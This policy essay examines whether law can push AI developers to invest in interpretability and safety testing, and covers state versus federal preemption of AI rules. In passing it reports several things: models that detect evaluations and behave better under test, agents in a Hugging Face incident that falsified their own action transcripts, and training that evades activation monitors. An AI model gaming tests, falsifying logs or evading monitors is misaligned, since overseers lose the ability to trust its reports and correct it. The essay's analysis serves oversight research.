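The credit bureau Equifax patented a neural network designed to produce the reasons that American law requires lenders to give when they refuse credit. Improving any one entry in an application can never lower the network's score, so the company can read the reasons for a refusal from the model. The law clearly helped motivate this research into making models understandable. But the method relies on entries where it is obvious which changes are improvements, such as debts and missed payments. It has no obvious equivalent for a language model, whose input is text.

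Papers on explainable AI multiplied after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. But in the same year DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a large programme on explainable AI, and companies were quickly adopting neural networks. No causal study has separated the law's effect from these influences, or shown that legal duties to explain increased research on models' internal computation. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes how that research began and mentions no legal duty. Chris Olah started it at Google with models that process images and continued it at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders then made it central to their company.

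Most lenders and suppliers can instead use free tools that approximate a model from outside. One of the best known, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a simple formula to the outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could defeat such a tool by building models that could tell the altered cases from real ones. A lender could use such a model to score real applicants by sex and the altered cases by an innocuous factor, and LIME would report the innocuous factor as the reason.

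In theory, legal duties to explain decisions could still create a market for better methods. Amodei wrote that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment, and that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations. But if regulators accept approximate explanations from free tools, a bank has little reason to pay for more accurate ones. Some banks are interested anyway. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the steps of a model's computation. Part of the reason for this interest may be that supervisors expect banks to control the risks of their models.

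### Claims that outside tests cannot support

Outside tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, not that it has no hidden goal. They want laws to treat these two kinds of claim separately, and they describe a pilot scheme in which developers would support some claims with evidence from inside the model. For a claim such as "this model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would submit:

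- a linear probe, which is a simple formula that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and predicts whether a request is of the forbidden kind;
- an activation-patching experiment, in which researchers alter parts of the model and check whether it stops refusing, to show that those parts cause the refusals;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the mechanism.

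An independent evaluator would repeat all this in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model secret, which would take one chip about a day. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance. For example, the probe would have to rank a forbidden request above a harmless one at least 95% of the time. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

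The pilot would be voluntary. Seth and Sankarapu think much of it is feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but not yet for models with more than 400 billion, because secure environments cannot run them efficiently. This limit probably excludes many of the models that worry regulators most.

The pilot also starts with a claim that is easier to check than the ones that motivate it. An evaluator can check refusals with a set of test requests, then use the internal evidence to help explain them. No comparable test set exists for a hidden goal nobody knows about. Researchers can plant goals in models and see whether a method finds them, but a naturally occurring goal may look different inside the model.

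### Access to the inside of a model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals as well as the ability to send it questions. This access lets them find successful attacks faster and retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability returns.

"Unlearning" is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers or researchers had released for public download. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who could only ask the model questions might see a low score on a hacking test and conclude that the knowledge was gone.

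Access to a model's internals can also make ordinary tests more trustworthy. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers found and suppressed the internal activity that represented this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more, which showed that the original tests had made its behaviour look slightly too good.

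Anthropic has also run a game in which four teams investigated a model with a planted fault, and three found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it cannot show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such access. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI told METR that the main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's own researchers. METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report never mention interpretability. If the law required developers to preserve any model involved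 in a serious incident and give investigators access to it, interpretability research on that model would be possible at little cost to the developer.

The EU's Code of Practice contains some of what auditors want. An appendix to its safety chapter says evaluation teams should have access to a model's activations where appropriate. The Code requires no particular interpretability method, but its requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations could extend to evidence from model internals once enough developers use it.

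### Whether the methods are ready

Amodei is one of the industry's strongest supporters of interpretability, but in 2025 he opposed mandating it. He wrote that the methods were so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

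Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two copies of a model trained together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

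Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive answers in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. That may be accurate enough for choosing which answers a person should check, but not for deciding whether a model is safe.

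Some apparent interpretability findings may be spurious. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. A regulator that accepted such explanations would reward developers for producing impressive documents, whether or not they described how the models work.

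A legal requirement could also make interpretability tools less reliable. If a developer has to show that a monitor of the model's internals flags nothing, it can keep training the model until the monitor stops flagging anything, and the model may only have learned to evade it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) showed that attackers can often reduce a monitor's detection rate from 100% to zero while the model still complies with most harmful requests.

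The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubts that regulators need to understand models' internals. He told VentureBeat that many of the best safety techniques, such as filtering a model's answers, don't involve examining its internals, and that people judge most technologies by how reliably they perform. This is a good argument for hiring software and most consumer products, but it is weaker when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The alternatives to internal evidence are therefore becoming less useful while regulators wait for better internal evidence.

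### A fixed requirement or a deadline

A law that required a specific interpretability method today would probably require the wrong one. For example, a 2024 law requiring developers to produce a complete account of their models' mechanisms would have kept researchers working on a programme that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since scaled back.

A deadline avoids this by requiring a result that nobody can yet achieve and leaving companies to find a way. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models. It set a similar target for nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. Carmakers did not have the technology to comply and had had little reason to develop it. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest American manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution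 controls, a case they settled. The new law allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, which was more than most cars cost.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed the main limits by a year, but it set interim limits that led manufacturers to put catalytic converters in most of their 1975 cars. After further delays by Congress, the original limits for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took full effect in 1980 and 1981, respectively. Congress also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. Even so, the law changed what companies researched. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell found in *Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation* (2011) that American patenting of emission controls increased when regulation tightened.

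Conditions for the converter were more favourable than they are for interpretability. Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s. Leaded petrol ruined it, but regulators could remove that major obstacle by requiring unleaded petrol. Companies such as Corning and Engelhard wanted to sell converters and their parts, so officials did not have to rely on the carmakers' view of what was possible. The law also set measurable limits, in grams per mile, without prescribing a device, and Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new engine and no converter.

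Interpretability has no standard measure like the grams per mile used for vehicle emissions. The nearest substitute may be a test of whether a developer's interpretability tools can find faults planted in a model. A law could bar developers from releasing a frontier model from 2030 onward unless their tools find at least 18 of 20 hidden goals that a government laboratory has planted in copies of the model, with few false alarms on unaltered copies. A tool that detects only 70% of such goals would find 18 or more about 4% of the time. The laboratory would have to keep inventing new kinds of goal, or developers would build tools that find only the old ones.

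Companies can cheat even on a good measure. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the higher emissions by testing cars on the road. This suggests that a deadline would work better if outsiders could also examine the AI models.

If no developer met the deadline, the state would have to ban new models or back down, and developers might expect it to back down. California had to back down in 1996 because batteries were not good enough to meet its target for 2% of large manufacturers' new cars sold in 1998 to produce no emissions. The risk may be greater in AI because so few companies are involved. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the EU Code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.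 If all of them do little to meet a target, each can claim that it is impossible.

The Clean Air Act allowed a manufacturer an extension only if, among other conditions, it had made a good-faith effort to comply. An AI law could copy this condition, which would make it harder for a developer that had spent almost nothing on interpretability to get more time.

The deadline is also a problem, because one late enough to be realistic could come after the models that most need interpreting. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

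### Credit for internal evidence

A regulator could instead give developers credit in their safety cases for evidence from a model's internals, for example by letting them release the model with a smaller safety margin. This would reward developers for useful tools now without making an immature method compulsory. The Code of Practice allows this by encouraging regulators to recognise new methods that achieve equal or greater safety more efficiently.

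The regulator would have to be careful about rewarding developers for finding no problems. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says that failing to find misalignment "tells us little". Suppose two developers each have a model with a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and neither developer's tool gives false alarms. The developer that invested more has a tool that finds 95% of hidden goals, while the other's finds 20%. If both tools find nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.6% for the first developer but only to about 8% for the second. The worse tool is also more likely to find nothing (98% against 90.5%), so rewarding that result would favour the developer that had invested less.

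The credit should depend on how well the tool finds planted faults, regardless of what it finds in the developer's own model. Developers would then gain by improving their tools.

### Outside researchers and public money

Many interpretability studies need little computing power, as Amodei noted when he encouraged academics to join the field, but academics often lack access to the most capable models. A law that gave approved researchers secure access to these models' activations would let universities do work that developers have little reason to pay for. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could already do some of this work, if their agreements allow it. Like public grants, access rights would increase the amount of research without adding much to developers' own spending.

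The US government has started to plan public funding. Breaking Defense reported that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 noted that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced such a programme, AI Forge. NSF says they are working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) says it wants to take on the early risk of foundational research to create "viable pathways" for frontier companies to invest in it. This addresses the copying problem, because companies are more willing to pay for research once someone else has shown it can work. But almost a year after the Action Plan, the agencies were still publishing a report and asking for ideas, so any effect on developers' budgets is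 some way off.

In 2025, Amodei proposed that companies spend more on interpretability, that governments make them disclose how they use it when testing models, and that export controls on chips be used to give researchers more time. He also warned competitors that they would lose commercially if they didn't invest in it. California passed SB 53 five months later, but developers can comply with it without reporting any interpretability work. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei had concluded by June 2026 that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough", and he wanted governments to have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments.

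In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In December 2026 its tools were useful but still fell short of that goal. The reasons Lindsey gives for the team's new priorities include the year's security incidents and the declining value of models' written reasoning, neither of which is a legal duty. Developers now need tools that explain misbehaviour after an incident, and they will probably pay for them without a law requiring it. Public grants and credit for proven tools would add most to slower research on whether a model that has never misbehaved is safe.

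## State rules, national rules and preemption

US states have passed most of the country's AI testing laws, but developers sell the same models nationwide. How much investment a state law adds therefore depends on what developers do outside that state and on whether Congress overrides it with federal law, which is called preemption.

### When one state's rule reaches everywhere

A developer pays for a safety test once per model, no matter how many customers the model has. If it runs a $5 million test to sell a model in California, it saves nothing by skipping the test for Texas. The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of a large market's strict standards the "California effect", after the state's rules on car exhaust.

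Cars were a harder case than AI testing because every cleaner car costs more to build. Federal law lets California set its own emission standards, with federal permission, and lets other states copy them. To avoid the extra cost, manufacturers for decades sold cleaner versions in California and dirtier ones in most other states. In the late 1990s, manufacturers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide from the 2001 model year, after several north-eastern states had moved to adopt California's standards.

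Some AI safeguards also cost more the more a model is used. Suppose monitoring all of a model's users costs $200 million a year, and a state with 12% of those users requires monitoring. The developer would save $176 million a year by monitoring only the users in that state. Developers should therefore be more likely to extend required testing beyond the state than required monitoring.

Companies can also avoid a rule, as some did with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish company to its American one, so the law no longer covered them, and the *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers. Microsoft, by contrast, extended the law's main new rights to its customers worldwide. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model that handles images as well as text from the EU, saying regulators there were unpredictable.

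A developer loses less by leaving a state where it does little business. If it earns $2 billion a year across the country, it would lose $200 million a year by leaving a state with a tenth of its business, so it would rather pay for a $5 million test the state required. If the state had only 0.2% of its business, it would lose $4 million and might leave.

A developer gains less by moving its headquarters out of a state, because the state can still regulate what the developer sells there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states. A state probably has less power over a model that a company trains and uses only outside its borders. This could limit California's proposed rules on in-house use and research compute if developers moved that work out of the state.

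A developer can also stay below a law's compute threshold. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and about 15 with between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers may be higher.

### Why the laws that passed add little

State laws also spread when legislators elsewhere copy them. CSIS found that bills with modest requirements, similar to what leading developers already did, became law, while the most demanding bills failed. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models. No later bill in the comparison included the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed SB 1047.

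CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it once its text was final. Other states can therefore copy a weak standard as easily as a strong one.

Laws like SB 53 add almost no investment at the leading developers, but they could increase it at companies that do less. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that made the other four match them could add a good deal of testing. SB 53 doesn't guarantee this, because companies write their own plans.

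The pattern may not last. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and California's new bills go well beyond industry practice. The comparison also ends in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What states and the national government can do

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that serious regulation of frontier AI will have to be federal, because no state can match the federal government's expertise, money or experience of writing technical rules. Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for auditors. Developers will pay those auditors, so Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being undemanding. New York gave its financial regulator some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could.

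The federal government also has secret intelligence about weapons and hackers, which most state officials cannot see. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' hacking abilities.

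Federal trade powers reach foreign companies and customers in ways that state law cannot. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock notes that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and that Anthropic had no due process. Such an order gives developers little incentive to run any particular test, because they cannot know in advance what would satisfy the department.

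States are better placed to experiment than the federal government, and they can act when it doesn't want to. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. If a single federal agency had all the power and neglected safety, nobody else could make up for it.

State experiments with regulation provide limited evidence of its effect on developers' testing. If developers test once for the whole country, a law in one state changes testing for customers in every state, and no state is left for comparison. Bias audits are easier to study by comparing states, because employers in different states can follow different rules.

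### The campaign against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told officials to identify burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws.

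The order didn't repeal any state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal attempt at preemption since then, argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can displace state law only with power granted by Congress, so the order works mainly through lawsuits and the threat to funding.

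In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused to suspend it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Its challenge is based on free speech, not preemption, so even a victory would do little to settle whether states may require safety tests.

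### The Great American AI Act

Only Congress can settle the question broadly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it would create federal duties based largely on the state laws.

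| | Existing state frontier laws | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties for smaller frontier developers | No minimum revenue | Only above $50 million in yearly revenue |
| Independent audits | Illinois only, once a year | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors |
| What auditors judge | Compliance and internal controls | Also whether the developer's safety measures are adequate |
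| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

The audits would probably increase investment the most, because the auditor would have to say whether a developer's plan was good enough. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for the documents developers publish. Bullock thinks this could force xAI, whose framework he calls "barebones", to disclose more.

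Daily fines could also make skipping a test more expensive than running it. If a developer skipped a $5 million test that its framework promised and stayed in breach for 60 days, the maximum fine would be $60 million. With a 20% chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $12 million. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the state penalties may be stricter, because state courts could count several violations in one day.

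The draft has weaknesses that could undo some of this. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, nobody could sue an auditor for losses caused by a model it had audited. Developers would choose their own auditors, so the threat of losing a federal licence would have to keep auditors honest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that CAISI's powers would also end after three years. The law would therefore give developers little reason to begin a five-year research programme.

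It is also unclear which state laws would survive. The draft protects general laws, common-law claims for damages and rules on the use of AI, so New York City's bias audit requirement for employers would probably remain. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's law on disclosing training data and part of its watermarking law among those the draft would preempt.

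Bullock expects courts to go further. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Courts could likewise strike down a rule on selling chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train them. Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly strike down Colorado's replacement AI act and parts of Texas's AI law, and might strike down some state laws protecting children from chatbots.

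Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. By December nobody had formally introduced the longer draft.

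### How uncertainty affects spending

Developers have to decide whether to prepare for state rules that Congress may preempt. Suppose a developer can build the facilities for a new test now for $10 million, or wait and build them in a hurry for $14 million if the rule survives. If the chance of preemption is *p*, waiting costs (1 − *p*) × $14 million on average. Building now is cheaper only if *p* is below about 29%.

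A developer that wants a test for its own reasons will accept a higher risk that the state rule requiring it will be preempted. Preemption also matters less if the federal law would require the same work. The Great American AI Act would keep requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, so developers can prepare for those with some confidence. It has no equivalent to California's proposed minimum share of compute for safety, so developers have more reason to wait before preparing for that.

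*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review of evidence from other fields for the Brookings Institution, found that regulation itself has mixed effects, whereas uncertainty about the rules consistently discourages investment, especially at smaller firms. It often makes sense for a company to wait before investing money it cannot recover. In one study, the first medical device of a new kind took about a third longer to get through American approval than later devices of that kind, and clear official guidance shortened the delay.

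They also cite a study of companies in 61 countries after the GDPR took effect. Profits fell by 8% on average at firms heavily exposed to European markets, but large IT service providers had no significant decline. This suggests that frontier developers would cope with changing rules better than small vendors of hiring software.

Nearly all this evidence concerns investment in products and research generally, not safety testing. Uncertainty could increase testing if developers feared a strict law and wanted to be ready. Carmakers reacted in both ways when emission rules were uncertain. In 2019, the first Trump administration was moving to weaken the federal rules and end California's power to set its own. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to make their cars cleaner nationwide than the weaker federal rules would require, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed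 the administration in court. General Motors changed sides weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, when stricter rules looked likely.

Companies prepare less for expected rules if legislators keep backing down. Those that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act spent money on duties that never took effect, so they have reason to wait next time.

### One national rule or many

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The California effect supports this argument. If California delays a model for six weeks, people in Ohio wait too, even though they cannot vote for California's legislators. A national law would also bind every American developer, wherever it trained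 its models.

The cost of complying with many different state laws is a weaker argument for preemption when applied to large developers. They would have to write several reports but could mostly rely on the same tests. Conflicting demands would be more serious, for example if two states assigned different evaluators to the same model and each could delay its release.

The best argument for state laws is that Congress may replace them with a standard it then fails to update. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". California could pass a law in 2027 requiring embedded evaluators or minimum safety spending, and the draft as written could block either requirement. A three-year pause is long in a field where the leading models change every few months.

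Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan so far for frontier safety but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would block so many future state laws. He would accept a law that displaced only the state rules it replaced, such as those on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Such a law would probably increase investment more than either the current draft or the state laws alone, because developers would face demanding federal audits and states could still add duties that Congress had not considered. The main drawback is that developers would still not know what the states might add.

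NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supports the draft but told Roll Call that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets. If Congress kept the preemption and weakened the audits, developers could have less reason to invest than they have now.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto any new law (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. It does want preemption, which Democrats could offer in exchange for stronger duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, though the elections could also bring a federal standard and tougher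 oversight. California's legislature could act first because it doesn't need Washington's agreement.
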